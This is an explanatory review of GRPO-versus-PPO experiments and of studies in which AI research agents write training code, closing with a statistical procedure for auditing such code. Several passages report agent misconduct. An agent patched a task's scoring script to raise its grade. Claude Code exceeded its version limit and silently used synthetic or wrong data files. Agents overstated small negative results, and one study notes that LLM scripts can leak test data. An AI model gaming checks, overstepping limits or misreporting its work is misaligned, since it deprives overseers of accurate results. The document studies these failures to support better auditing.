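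Changes in a model's behaviour, like changes in its accuracy, need to be measured against the base model. DeepSeek had reported that R1-Zero learned to stop and reconsider its work through reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero used them more often, but this self-correction did not necessarily lead to higher accuracy.

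### A "fundamental" advantage of GRPO over REINFORCE++

Xi and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE++, another method without a value network, on three kinds of task: a crafting game (TextCraft), navigation in a grid world (BabyAI) and answering questions with a search engine. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Method | TextCraft | BabyAI | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 75.00 | 93.33 | 25.75 |
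| Qwen2.5-3B | REINFORCE++ | 28.00 | 70.00 | 13.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 83.00 | 92.22 | 34.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | REINFORCE++ | 73.00 | 84.44 | 24.00 |

They point out that the 3B model with GRPO beat the 7B model with REINFORCE++ and conclude that GRPO has a "fundamental algorithmic advantage" that matters more than model size.

The table does not support the comparison with model size. On TextCraft, moving from 3B to 7B raised REINFORCE++ by 45 points, about as much as switching to GRPO did at 3B (47 points). At 7B, GRPO led by only 10 points. The published percentages imply test sets of 100 tasks for TextCraft, 90 for BabyAI and 400 for search. With so few tasks, the small GRPO model's leads over the large REINFORCE++ model (2, 9 and 1.75 points) are all within two standard errors, as are GRPO's leads at 7B on TextCraft and BabyAI. Its leads at 3B, and on search at both sizes, are too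 large to be explained by chance in the choice of test tasks, but this does not rule out chance variation in training. The main results also list 89 for the 7B GRPO model on TextCraft, not 83, a difference as large as many of the gaps the paper interprets.

Xi and colleagues' explanation of the gap also has problems. They attribute it to GRPO's "learned baseline" and to the noisy whole-episode returns of REINFORCE++. But GRPO has no learned baseline, which is its main difference from PPO, and it also uses whole-episode returns. The paper describes both GRPO and REINFORCE++ as using PPO-style clipping and having no value network.

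A more likely algorithmic cause is the comparison within a group. REINFORCE++ usually normalizes over a whole batch of different tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a batch have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 10%. A failure on a hard task gets −0.5 against the batch average of 50%, even though failure was the expected outcome, but only −0.1 against its own group's average. Grouping should therefore reduce noise when tasks vary in difficulty. RLOO groups answers in the same way and is available in the framework, so adding it to the comparison would have tested this explanation directly.

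Implementation details may also account for some of the gap. Xi and colleagues list GRPO's settings for their web tasks, including a learning rate of 0.0000005, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and four attempts per task, but their discussion of the comparison gives no learning rate, search budget or number of seeds for REINFORCE++. Settings mattered a lot in the study's search environment, where runs with ten turns of interaction learned quickly and then collapsed, while runs with five turns were stable but stopped improving at a lower level. REINFORCE++ may have collapsed at 3B because it needed different settings. The experiment is decent evidence that GRPO worked better in this framework as configured, but not that its advantage is fundamental.

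### GRPO against a real learned baseline

*Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with PPO, which has a learned baseline, on the control tasks for which PPO was designed. It also tested several simpler variants that replaced the value network with a random number, a running average of returns or the batch mean, or used no baseline at all. Each method ran on five tasks, with ten seeds per task and a million steps per run. All used the same networks, optimizer, learning rate and clipping limit.

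PPO with its value network clearly beat every variant on four tasks: Acrobot, a continuous version of Mountain Car, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The variants without a value network, including GRPO, performed about the same as one another. PPO did not clearly win on CartPole, where it often reached the maximum score of 500 and then got worse. De Oliveira and colleagues suspect that too many updates caused the decline, and they acknowledge that PPO's CartPole result may be too low because they did little tuning.

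If a robot walks well for 900 steps and then stumbles, GRPO gives all its actions the same advantage, including the good ones. Estimates from a value network can show that the robot's expected return fell at step 900, so the actions just before it can get lower advantages.

Still, the programs differed in more than the baseline. PPO collected 128 steps from each of eight parallel simulations per update and used a discount of 0.99. The others collected whole episodes before each update and used a discount of 1. An episode of HalfCheetah always lasts 1,000 steps, so GRPO needed 8,000 steps per update and took about 500 gradient steps in total, while PPO took about 3,900 at the same learning rate. PPO did much worse on HalfCheetah when an extra experiment also gave it full episodes. The value network may help there mainly by letting the program update before an episode ends.

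The discount mattered too. None of the variants without a value network learned HalfCheetah with a discount of 1, but GRPO learned it with lower discounts, and 0.9 worked best. HalfCheetah is the only one of the five tasks that never ends early, so its episode length doesn't reflect how well the agent did. On the other tasks, a discount of 0.99 was often best.

Groups of eight episodes generally beat larger ones, which is surprising because a larger group gives a steadier average. Larger groups allow fewer updates, only about 15 in a million-step HalfCheetah run with 64 episodes per group, but the smaller groups mostly kept their advantage when the researchers compared runs by number of updates. They attribute the advantage to the groups mixing episodes from different starting states, whereas a language model's group always shares a prompt. If they are right, the experiment offers little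 evidence about the best group size for language models.

These results also leave open why GRPO works for language models, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that language tasks suit GRPO because the reward comes at the end, episodes have clear boundaries and the model is already competent before training. Asadulaev and colleagues propose instead that the gradient carries information about future reward back to earlier tokens through the attention connections that link positions in the text. They prove a version of this for a smoothed model with continuous actions. They also bound the error for real tokens, which is smaller when the model is nearly certain of each token. But supervised training sends gradients through the same connections, so this mechanism does not by itself explain what GRPO gains from rewards.

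## Training code written by AI agents: what has been observed

The comparisons so far all used programs written by people. AI research agents, language-model systems that write and run experiment code with little human help, now write training code too. Researchers have mostly measured how much these agents can raise a score, and few have looked at which lines of code raised it. The evidence is therefore thinner than it is for PPO, and some of it comes from programs that don't train a model.

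### Propose, run, score, keep

An agent usually begins with a working program and a number to improve, such as accuracy on a set of test questions. It changes the program, runs it and reads the score. Further changes start from the best version so far, and the cycle repeats until time or money runs out. The overview *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of Autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy that runs a short cycle of this kind on the training code of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models.

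Each version gets a single score, even when it combines several changes. Suppose a proposal replaces the loss function, which raises accuracy by 2 points, warms up the learning rate, which has no effect, and doubles the batch size, which lowers accuracy by half a point. The new version scores 1.5 points higher, so the agent keeps all three changes. Later proposals build on the doubled batch size, and some may come to depend on it. Removing the warm-up would not change the score, so the cycle gives the agent no incentive to try it.

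Human researchers also pile up changes this way. An agent can do it a hundred times in a week without anyone reading the code.

### Seven rewrites kept out of 99

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, documented this kind of selection in detail, though in an agent's own code rather than a training script. Their system, AIDE², from Weco AI, has two levels. An inner agent writes programs for a fixed set of tasks, some of which involve training a model. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, for example the rule for choosing which version of a program to work on next. Each rewritten agent submits one program per task, and its grade is the average score of those programs on hidden data. While it works, the inner agent sees only a separate public score. A rewrite is kept only if its grade is higher than that of every earlier version,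 and a fixed budget per task keeps an agent from winning by spending more.

In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The hidden scores helped the system reject rewrites that looked better on the public score. Across three such runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score.

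The number of acceptances is weak evidence for the sustained trend that Srikanth and colleagues infer from it. If all 100 versions were equally good and their grades differed only by chance, the second would have a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the third 1/3, and so on up to 1/100. These chances add up to about 4.2, so about four apparent improvements would be expected by chance alone. The size of the rise is better evidence, because 0.075 is more than ten times the differences of 0.004 to 0.007 that the group regards as within the noise. The final agent also did better on tasks not used for selection. The table gives mean scores and standard errors.

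| Benchmark | Initial agent | After five accepted rewrites | After all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |

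The seven rewrites together clearly helped. The last two made a clear difference only on the programming contests, although both had passed the same hidden test as the others.

The final agent contains at least one rule that does nothing. The rule lowers each candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the top candidates, to avoid picking a program that scored well by luck. Suppose three candidates score 0.80, 0.76 and 0.70, and the penalty is half the distance from the median. The adjusted scores are 0.78, 0.76 and 0.67, in the same order. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over their logged runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice. The rule looks sensible, so someone who only read the code might credit it for the agent's results.

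The rewritten agent also patches one task's scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. With the patch, an agent can earn a higher grade on that task without writing better programs. The paper doesn't report how much of the rise in the grade came from the patch, but the patch can't explain the gains on the other benchmarks.

Prompt length may also matter. The initial agent put its whole history into every prompt, and five of its 54 runs on FML-Bench stopped early because the prompt became too long for the model to read. The final agent uses short summaries. Even if those five runs scored nothing, the crashes would account for only about 1.5 of the 4.7 points gained on the benchmark by the fifth accepted rewrite, so most of that gain came from something else. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which components drive performance or which are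 unused leftovers from earlier steps.

### New code that never ran

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested agents on editing real training code. The first version of the benchmark has eight research problems, each with a public code repository and an established method for the agent to improve. The agents were The AI Scientist, a commercial version of Weco's AIDE, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each had three rounds of up to 100 steps, and the researchers kept the best result on the test set.

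AIDE sometimes wrote new classes or components that the running program never used, so the program trained exactly as before. Zou and colleagues suspect this happened because AIDE can edit only one file, while a research codebase spreads its logic over many.

On two of the eight problems, AIDE's best score matched the original method's to four decimal places, whether it used GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of these problems tests whether a classifier still works when the colours in its images become misleading. On that problem, AIDE with Gemini produced the most varied code of any agent on any problem, but its best score was no higher than the original method's. The measure of variety converts each version of the code into a vector and averages the vectors' distances from their centre.

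The ties could have explanations other than unused code. With GPT-5, AIDE completed only two of its 100 steps on that problem. It may also have fallen back on the original program when every edit did worse. The direct observation of unused components is stronger evidence than the ties, but the group doesn't report how often components went unused.

They also sorted the changes behind each agent's best and worst results by type. Among the worst results, five of AIDE's 16 came from implementation or execution faults, compared with none of The AI Scientist's 16 and one of Claude Code's eight. Among the best, they labelled 10 of AIDE's 12 changes as algorithmic. That label describes what the agent changed, but establishing that the algorithmic part raised the score would require removing the rest.

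Unused code is harmless if a program gives the same score every time, but training scores usually vary between runs. The top score in a large search is therefore partly due to luck, and it may well belong to a version with a disconnected component. An agent that keeps the top-scoring version would keep that component and might describe it as the reason for the gain.

### A win in every case

Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, gave Claude Code eleven published algorithms, each from a different field. Suwannik prompted it to reproduce the published result and then try up to 20 versions, saving the code, the results and a written plan for each. Claude Code reported an improvement in all eleven cases, each within a working day.

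In the graph machine-learning case, the agent got its reported 8% gain in accuracy by replacing the paper's method with a different one. Its twentieth version still trailed, so it continued past the limit and needed 38 versions in all. The result may be useful to someone who only wants accurate predictions, but it is not evidence that the published method can be improved. Suwannik labels it an algorithm replacement, which the score alone would not reveal.

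The agent was to stop as soon as it beat the paper's reported figure, a rule that makes a win likely even when nothing has improved. If that figure came from one noisy run and the agent's changes have no effect, the published run has only a 1 in 21 chance of being better than all of the agent's first 20 tries, so the agent will beat it 95% of the time. Chance can't explain the largest results, such as a program that ran 193 times faster, but it could easily produce a small gain in accuracy.

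Suwannik did not audit the code line by line or run it outside Claude Code, and calls the results preliminary. The agent sometimes used synthetic data or the wrong dataset files without reporting it. Most of the eleven cases concern speed or other algorithms, so the study provides little evidence about training code.

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) used a similar stopping rule in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. Their system takes a published paper and its code, has Claude Code implement a new idea, and then modifies the program until it beats the original, up to a limit of 50 modifications. They acknowledge that some of its successes may be due to chance and may not carry over to other datasets. Only one of the three methods it started from involves training; that method adapts an image model using a few examples.

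### Ablations that agents run on their own work

Jr. AI Scientist runs ablations once it has a winning program. The coding agent writes a description of the method, a language model proposes tests based on it, and the coding agent writes the scripts. The tests vary important hyperparameters or measure what each component contributes. AI reviewers at a conference for AI-written papers rejected the papers but generally praised these ablations as comprehensive.

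The tests can cover only what the description includes. The design doesn't single out inherited defaults, schedules or evaluation settings, so a learning-rate schedule gets tested only if the agent happened to describe it. If the description had been PPO's 2017 paper, the system would have tested the clip and probably missed the 0.01 scale on the policy's last layer, which the paper leaves out. An agent that writes its description from the code may include more than a paper does, but it can easily omit a default it never touched. The ablations also run only on the new program and don't add its extra changes to the original program, so they can't show whether the original would have gained as much.

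*ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent diagnoses a language model's mistakes, looks for a published remedy, prepares training data and retrains the model. With 24 hours and the equivalent of eight H20 GPUs, the system raised the average score of a small base model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, by 18.29 points over 11 tasks.

To find out how much three of the system's modules contribute, Yao and colleagues replaced each in turn with a simpler version. On five tasks, with two runs each, the full system averaged 60.41%. Replacing the diagnosis of errors lowered the average by 7.70 points, the structured choice of a remedy by 5.49, and the checks before full training by 9.72. The agent then chose different data and settings in each variant, so the differences measure the total effect of a module. Yao and colleagues say the differences don't isolate any single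 check or data choice.

A separate 100-hour run on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, shows the bundling in more detail. The step counts in the table are approximate, calculated from each dataset's size, three passes over the data and batches of 128.

| Attempt | Continued from | Training data | Learning rate | Length limit (tokens) | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
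| 3 | 2 | Mixture of three general sources | 0.00001 | 4,096 | 1,640 |
| 4 | 3 | Targeted examples and some earlier ones | 0.000005 | 4,096 | 850 |
| 5 | 3 | Attempt 3's mixture plus targeted examples | 0.00001 | 4,096 | 2,180 |
| 6 | 5 | Attempt 5's data plus more targeted examples | 0.00001 | 4,096 | 2,520 |
| 7 | 6 | Reasoning with self-checks | 0.00001 | 8,192 | 480 |

Accuracy was 74.72% after attempt 3, fell after attempt 4 and reached 85.18% after attempt 7. Attempt 4 changed the data, halved the learning rate and took about half as many steps. The data change is the more likely cause of the drop, since a lower rate and fewer steps should have moved the model less from its starting point. The cause of the gain in attempt 7 is less clear, because that attempt added a new kind of data (reasoning examples), doubled the length limit and took about a fifth as many steps as attempt 6. The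 reasoning examples may have needed the longer limit, which would make it part of the same idea, or the limit may have helped by itself. No run tested the two changes separately.

An agent can also fix an ordinary bug in the same step as it tries a new idea. In one run on a test of general knowledge, the agent switched to shorter answers and repaired the code that marks where an answer ends. A model trained with that marker wrong may stop too early or keep going after it has answered. In the variant without the checks before training, this bug remained and the final score was 52.51%, below the model's starting score of 58.66%. Yao and colleagues caution that their records don't show that any one fault caused a particular change in score.

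Agents can also change one thing at a time, which makes the effect of each change easy to identify. In a mathematics run without the diagnosis module, the agent spent its last two rounds adjusting only the scaling factor of a small set of added weights, first to 0.48 and then to 0.30. That variant finished at 56.00%, behind the full system's 63.52%. Searching this way may be slower.

### What still rests on human-written code

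The idea that incidental details produce a large share of agents' training gains, as they did for PPO, is inferred from code that people wrote. Testing it would require comparing the agent's program with the original, each with and without the incidental changes, as Engstrom and colleagues did with PPO and TRPO. None of these experiments with agents includes that comparison or traces a trained model's higher score to particular lines of code.

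The closest thing to such tracing is a speed improvement. Claude Code found that a slow conversion function in a physics library was solving a harder problem than necessary, and removed the extra work. Programmers can time each function to find the slow ones, but no comparable tool shows where accuracy comes from.

Short training scripts with a fixed score would be a good place to look for gains from implementation details. Kirgis and colleagues list two examples besides Autoresearch: an automated search over configurations for training a small GPT model quickly, and a project in which parallel agents improved how a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Both teams reported beating the human results they compared against, but a fixed score measures such a gain without identifying its source.

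Agents could do better than people here. They usually start from the original program and edit it, so the two versions share most defaults, unlike the separate codebases used to compare PPO and TRPO. Their logs can also be complete. ImproveAnyTask records every attempt, including failures, with its data and settings, and a replay of logged runs exposed the idle rule in AIDE². Repeat runs can also be quick. Suwannik mostly chose programs that finish within 30 seconds, so 20 repeats would take about ten minutes.

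These advantages have limits. Repeating a whole AIDE² run is expensive. Srikanth and colleagues compared two outer agents with only three runs each, and the final grades of 0.780 and 0.782 did not show which was better. Agents also don't always use the resources they have. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they spent less than half the credits and presented negative results from small samples as substantive findings. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' attempts.

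## How to audit AI-written training code for effects carried by incidental details

When an AI agent delivers an improved training program, the recipient usually has the old program, the new one, a score for each and the agent's explanation of the difference. The procedure below tests that explanation. It combines methods from the PPO studies with standard rules for planning experiments. These methods have a track record on human-written code but almost none on agent-written code.

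### Listing the differences

The auditor first lists every way the new program behaves differently from the old one. The auditor can start by comparing the source files, but this shows only the lines the agent edited. It misses defaults that changed with a library upgrade and settings the program computes from the machine it runs on. Both programs should print their complete settings, including defaults, at the start of a run so that the auditor can compare them.

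| Where to look | Example of a difference | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam's epsilon, which differs between PyTorch and TensorFlow | Print the optimizer's settings after the program creates it |
| Schedules | A learning rate that falls to zero over a longer planned run | Log the rate at every step |
| Number formats | Token scores in 16 bits instead of 32 | Record the format of each layer's output |
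| Data | A new filter, order or length limit | Compare the first few batches |
| Machine | A number of parallel games equal to the number of processors | Record the value used, not the rule |
| Evaluation | A new prompt template, test set or logged score | Score both trained models with the same evaluation code |

The last row takes the least compute to check because it needs no training. If the old model gains three points under the new evaluation code, those three points did not come from the new training method. The data row is also suspect. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent that competes in machine-learning contests, reports that scripts written by language models can use the test data while preparing the training data. The researchers added a checker that reads the data-preparation code before the script runs.

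Whenever Andrychowicz and colleagues reached a decision in their program that had alternatives, or that they could not clearly justify, they turned it into a setting. An auditor can ask the agent to do the same with its own edits, so that each difference becomes a switch between the old and new behavior. With every switch set to the old behavior, the new program should reproduce the old one. Differential testing can check this by comparing the two programs' advantages, gradients and first weight update on the same batch and seed. Any mismatch means that the list of differences is incomplete.

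Another useful check is to flip each switch in turn and take one training step. If the weights are identical, either the new code never runs or it makes no difference at that point in training, as with PPO's clip on the first step of a batch. A second or third step is usually enough to tell which.

The auditor then sorts the list into the agent's headline idea, bug repairs and incidental details. Repairs go into both programs so that neither side of the comparison is broken. The auditor should do the sorting before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to count whatever worked as part of the idea. A detail may be hard to place if it is co-adapted with the idea, as the tanh function is with SAC, so that nobody would use the idea without it. It is best to treat such a detail as incidental and let the experiment show how much the idea depends on it.

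### Four programs and an invented case

The central experiment is to add the incidental details to the old method and remove them from the new one. Together with the two original programs, this gives four programs, the same design Engstrom and colleagues used for PPO and TRPO.

In an invented example, an agent reports that its new loss function raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 68%. The list of differences shows that the agent also added a learning-rate warm-up, changed the batch size and moved the final layer to 32 bits. The auditor trains the two missing programs and gets these scores.

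| | Old details | New details |
|---|---|---|
| Old loss | 60 | 67 |
| New loss | 61 | 68 |

The new loss adds one point with either set of implementation details, and the new details add seven points with either loss. The agent wrongly credited the loss for a gain that came mostly from the details.

The split is this clean only because the loss and the details do not interact. *CONCORD-Rec*, a study of recommendation systems, gives the usual measure of an interaction between two components. In *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) it is

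$$M_{11} - M_{10} - M_{01} + M_{00},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the score with both components, $M_{00}$ the score with neither, and the other two the scores with one each. Here it comes to 68 − 61 − 67 + 60 = 0. The same starting and final scores could hide quite different situations.

| Situation | Neither | New loss only | New details only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details do most of the work | 60 | 61 | 67 | 68 | 0 |
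| Loss and details work only together | 60 | 60 | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| Either one is nearly enough | 60 | 67 | 67 | 68 | −6 |

In the second situation, the agent's loss helps only when combined with the details. In the third, the loss and the details each improve results on their own, but adding one to the other gains little. Only running the two added programs can distinguish the three cases.

All four programs have to train from scratch. Disabling part of a finished model takes less compute, but it measures something different. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), a study of networks that label each element of a sequence, reports that in networks with one kind of normalization, the effect of disabling a component differed about tenfold from the effect of retraining without it. Many training details, such as a warm-up, also leave nothing in the finished model to disable.

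Equal tuning is harder with an agent than with a human author, because the agent's search was itself a form of tuning. If the agent tried 100 versions of the new program, it had 100 chances to improve that program's settings, while the old method's settings may date from before the project began. The auditor can correct for this by having the same agent tune each of the four programs with the same budget and permitted ranges, while the switches stay fixed. The ranges should be wide, because a grid centred on the agent's final settings favours the program those settings came from. A best value at the edge of the grid suggests that the search stopped too early. The auditor then reruns each program's chosen settings with fresh seeds and counts only those runs.

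### A reference program and a log

Even a fair comparison can use a weak implementation of the old method. Before trusting the old method's score of 60 in the invented case, the auditor should check it against a published score or an independent implementation run under the same conditions. If a respected library gets 66 from the old method, the agent mostly fixed a poor implementation, and neither its loss nor its details amount to an eight-point advance. Checking against one reference program gives only partial protection, because popular libraries copy from one another.

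The auditor should also record quantities during training, which takes almost no extra effort if the logging is in place before the runs start. Engstrom and colleagues did this every 25 steps for their PPO and TRPO agents, because they could not tell from final rewards whether a method keeps each new policy close to the last. For a policy gradient method, useful quantities include the KL divergence between successive policies, the largest probability ratio, the share of actions that the clip blocks, the gradient norm before clipping and the value network's error against observed returns. For a language model, the auditor should also record the lengths of right and wrong answers and the share that hit the length limit.

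An auditor can use these logs to test the agent's explanation as well as its score. Suppose the agent in the invented case claims that its loss helps by keeping policy updates small. Then the KL divergence should fall when the new loss replaces the old one with the details held fixed. If it falls only when the details change, the explanation is wrong, even if the loss improves the score. A fall under the new loss is weaker evidence in the explanation's favor, because the smaller KL divergence may not be what improved the score.

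### Why removing one detail at a time can mislead

Once the four programs show that the details matter, the auditor will want to know which ones. The common method is to remove one detail at a time from the finished program and measure how much the score drops. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, calls this leave-one-out. The method works badly when two details have the same effect.

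In another invented example, a program scores 100 without details A and B, 120 with either one alone, and 120 with both.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 100 | 120 |
| With A | 120 | 120 |

Removing A from the finished program leaves the score at 120, and so does removing B. An auditor who relies on these results will conclude that both details are useless, but deleting both lowers the score by 20 points. The guide's other main design, add-one-in, starts from the old program and adds details in sequence. Whichever detail is added first appears to contribute 20 points, and the second appears to contribute nothing.

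Running both designs can reveal details that substitute for one another. If adding a detail to the old program helps, but removing it from the new one does no harm, the detail probably has a substitute. For four details, this takes ten programs (four additions, four removals, and the unmodified old and new programs) instead of the 16 in a full factorial design. The two designs can still miss more complicated interactions. If A and B work only as a pair, and a third detail C has the same effect alone, neither design shows an effect for A or B.

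Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with a number format in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and used fitted curves to estimate the pass rate each recipe would eventually reach. Computing the model's final scores for each token in 32 bits raised that estimate from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeats of their finished recipe suggested a margin of about 0.02, so the gain was much larger than the noise. But removing the 32-bit change from the finished recipe, which included several other improvements, hardly changed the result.

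Their explanation is that the 32-bit format fixes numerical instability, which affects GRPO-style losses much more than the loss in the finished recipe. They kept the format, and when they repeated the test without it on a larger mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only part of its network), the 32-bit version did better. An agent that pruned its code by testing one removal at a time on the small model would have dropped the 32-bit format.

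### How many runs it takes

The number of seeds depends on how large an effect the auditor wants to detect compared with the noise. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, offered medical statisticians a rule short enough to memorize:

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of runs per program, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in seed, and $d$ is the difference to detect. With that many runs, a test at the usual 5% level finds a real difference of size $d$ 80% of the time. The 16 comes from the standard error of a difference between two averages, $s\sqrt{2/n}$. The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to succeed that often, and $2 \times 2.8^2$ is about 16.

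| Effect, in standard deviations | Runs per program | Runs for four programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 256 |
| 0.25 | 256 | 1,024 |

The rule slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. In Lehr's table, the true power is 72% when the rule gives six runs, so it makes sense to add one or two. Testing a dozen details also produces false alarms more often than testing one, so an auditor may prefer a 1% significance level, which raises the 16 in the rule to 23.5.

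These numbers are much larger than the three or five seeds used in most papers, but an audit can often use fewer runs. Suppose the standard deviation in the invented case is 2 points. By the rule, confirming that the loss adds one point would take 64 runs per program. But the agent claimed eight points, and five runs per program are enough to refute that. Averaged over both sets of details, the loss's estimated effect then has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.9 points, so an estimate of 1 has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 3. The twenty runs are enough to show that the loss did not produce most of the gain, but not whether it has any effect.

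Measuring an interaction takes more runs, because it combines four averages and is twice as noisy as that averaged effect. With five runs per program, its interval is about ±4 points, which is narrow enough to detect the +8 or the −6 in the earlier table but not an interaction of 2 points.

Separating the effects of the details multiplies the number of programs. With five learning rates and five seeds per combination, testing every combination takes 400 runs for four details (16 combinations) and 12,800 runs for nine (512 combinations).

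The full grid does not need 64 seeds per combination, because every run helps to measure every detail. With 16 combinations and five seeds, 40 of the 80 runs have a given detail and 40 do not. By Lehr's rule, that is enough to detect an average effect of about 0.63 standard deviations, provided the analysis accounts for the other details. The average can mislead when details interact. In the example with A and B, each detail would show an average effect of 10 points, although its actual effect is either 20 points or zero, depending on whether the other is present.

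### Cheaper designs and their blind spots

A fractional design runs a chosen part of the full grid. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used one to test four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for physics simulators: document search, a check that runs whenever the agent tries to finish, an optional checking tool and a memory sheet. Of the 16 combinations, the researchers ran the eight in which an even number of additions was on. Each addition is then on in four combinations and off in four, and the four on/off settings of any two additions appear equally often, so the average effect of one addition can be separated from that of another.

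With three runs per combination, document search lowered the score by 0.037, and the other three effects were within 0.011 of zero. Testing only half the grid saves runs but makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. To see whether document search interacts with the final check, one compares the four combinations where the two have the same setting (average 0.893) with the four where they differ (0.904). But in this half of the grid, the optional tool and the memory sheet also have the same setting in the first four combinations and different settings in the other four, so the gap of 0.010 could come from either pair or from noise. Two of the additions also ran the same checking program, so their effects partly measure the same thing, whichever combinations are tested.

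The same method tests nine details in 32 combinations instead of 512 if the auditor accepts this confusion between pairs, or in 128 if every pair has to be distinguishable. If four or five of the details turn out to matter, a full grid on those is practical. *CONCORD-Rec* reduced the number of runs differently, by testing all eight combinations of its three main components and then adding a fourth only to the best combination and the most informative comparison programs.

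Group testing works well when only a few items on a long list matter. Laboratories screen blood this way, testing a mixture of many people's samples and then testing individuals only if the mixture is positive. To audit training code, the auditor reverts half of the changes. If the gain disappears, the responsible change is in that half; otherwise it is in the other half. Repeating this on the half that contains the change narrows 16 candidates to one in four rounds, instead of 16 separate removals.

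The method assumes that a single change produced the gain. If two changes are substitutes and fall into different halves, reverting either half shows no loss, so the first round misleads the auditor whichever half they test. A helpful change and a harmful one in the same half can cancel out, and a gain made of ten small effects has no single source to find. Noise can also cause a mistake in an early round, which sends every later round to the wrong half. If each of four rounds has to detect a real loss, and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole search succeeds only 41% of the time. Testing both halves in every round takes twice as many runs, but it exposes substitutes because neither half seems to matter.

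### If the gain is real, does its source matter?

If the program will train only one model, once, it is reasonable to accept the improvement from 60 to 68 without a full audit, which would be a poor use of computing time. The evaluation check is still worth doing, because a gain that comes from a changed test is useless.

The source of a gain matters when people reuse the result, and it matters more as more decisions depend on it. A team that moves the new loss to its next model without the warm-up, batch size and number format will gain about one point instead of eight. Other researchers may spend months refining the loss, and an agent that builds on its own record of what worked will propose more losses when it should be looking at batch sizes.

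How well an audit works also depends on how many changes arrive, because people have limited time to examine them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) merged per engineer. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times.

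| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

Reverted changes did not become more common, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that reverts miss many kinds of defect. For training code, a steady revert rate would be weak evidence, because engineers revert changes that break something, and code that leads them to credit the wrong component for a gain still trains well. The study covers one company with unusually broad access to AI tools, and most of its code was ordinary business software, so its percentages may not hold at a research laboratory. But a procedure that needs a person to read every line of every experiment would probably fail there for the same reason.

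Auditors should spend their time on the steps that need judgement, which are sorting the list of differences and choosing which claims are worth testing with four programs. A good description of the change makes both quicker. The company in the study labelled pull requests written by AI, but the label doesn't show how the code's behaviour changed. A more useful description would list every difference with its old and new values, the number of versions the agent tried, the tuning budget and seeds behind each score, and the differences that nobody has tested.

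### Can agents run the ablations themselves?

AI agents can do much of this auditing. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reproduces a published program's reported result, then tests the program's components, making each change in a separate copy of the same starting code. On three programs that predict how cells respond to genetic changes, the agent completed the whole process in 88.9% of attempts and identified the critical components with 93.3% accuracy.

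The second figure depends on what counts as critical. Xia and colleagues define a component's importance as the change in score when only that component is removed, and they call it critical if the change is at least 5%. By that definition, neither A nor B in the example above is critical, although removing both would lower the score by a sixth. The expert answers that the agent had to match use the same measure, so an agent could reach 100% and still miss every pair of components that can substitute for each other. This is a limit of the target, and it would be easy to set a better one.

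Agents' choice of tests is a harder problem to fix. *AblationBench* (2025) measured how well language models propose ablations for research papers, and found them better at suggesting components to remove than replacements to try. The replacements they proposed often just varied a hyperparameter. Most incidental details, such as Adam's epsilon or a number format, can't be removed, so testing them means restoring the old value. The models also tended to propose a fixed number of tests without putting the most informative first.

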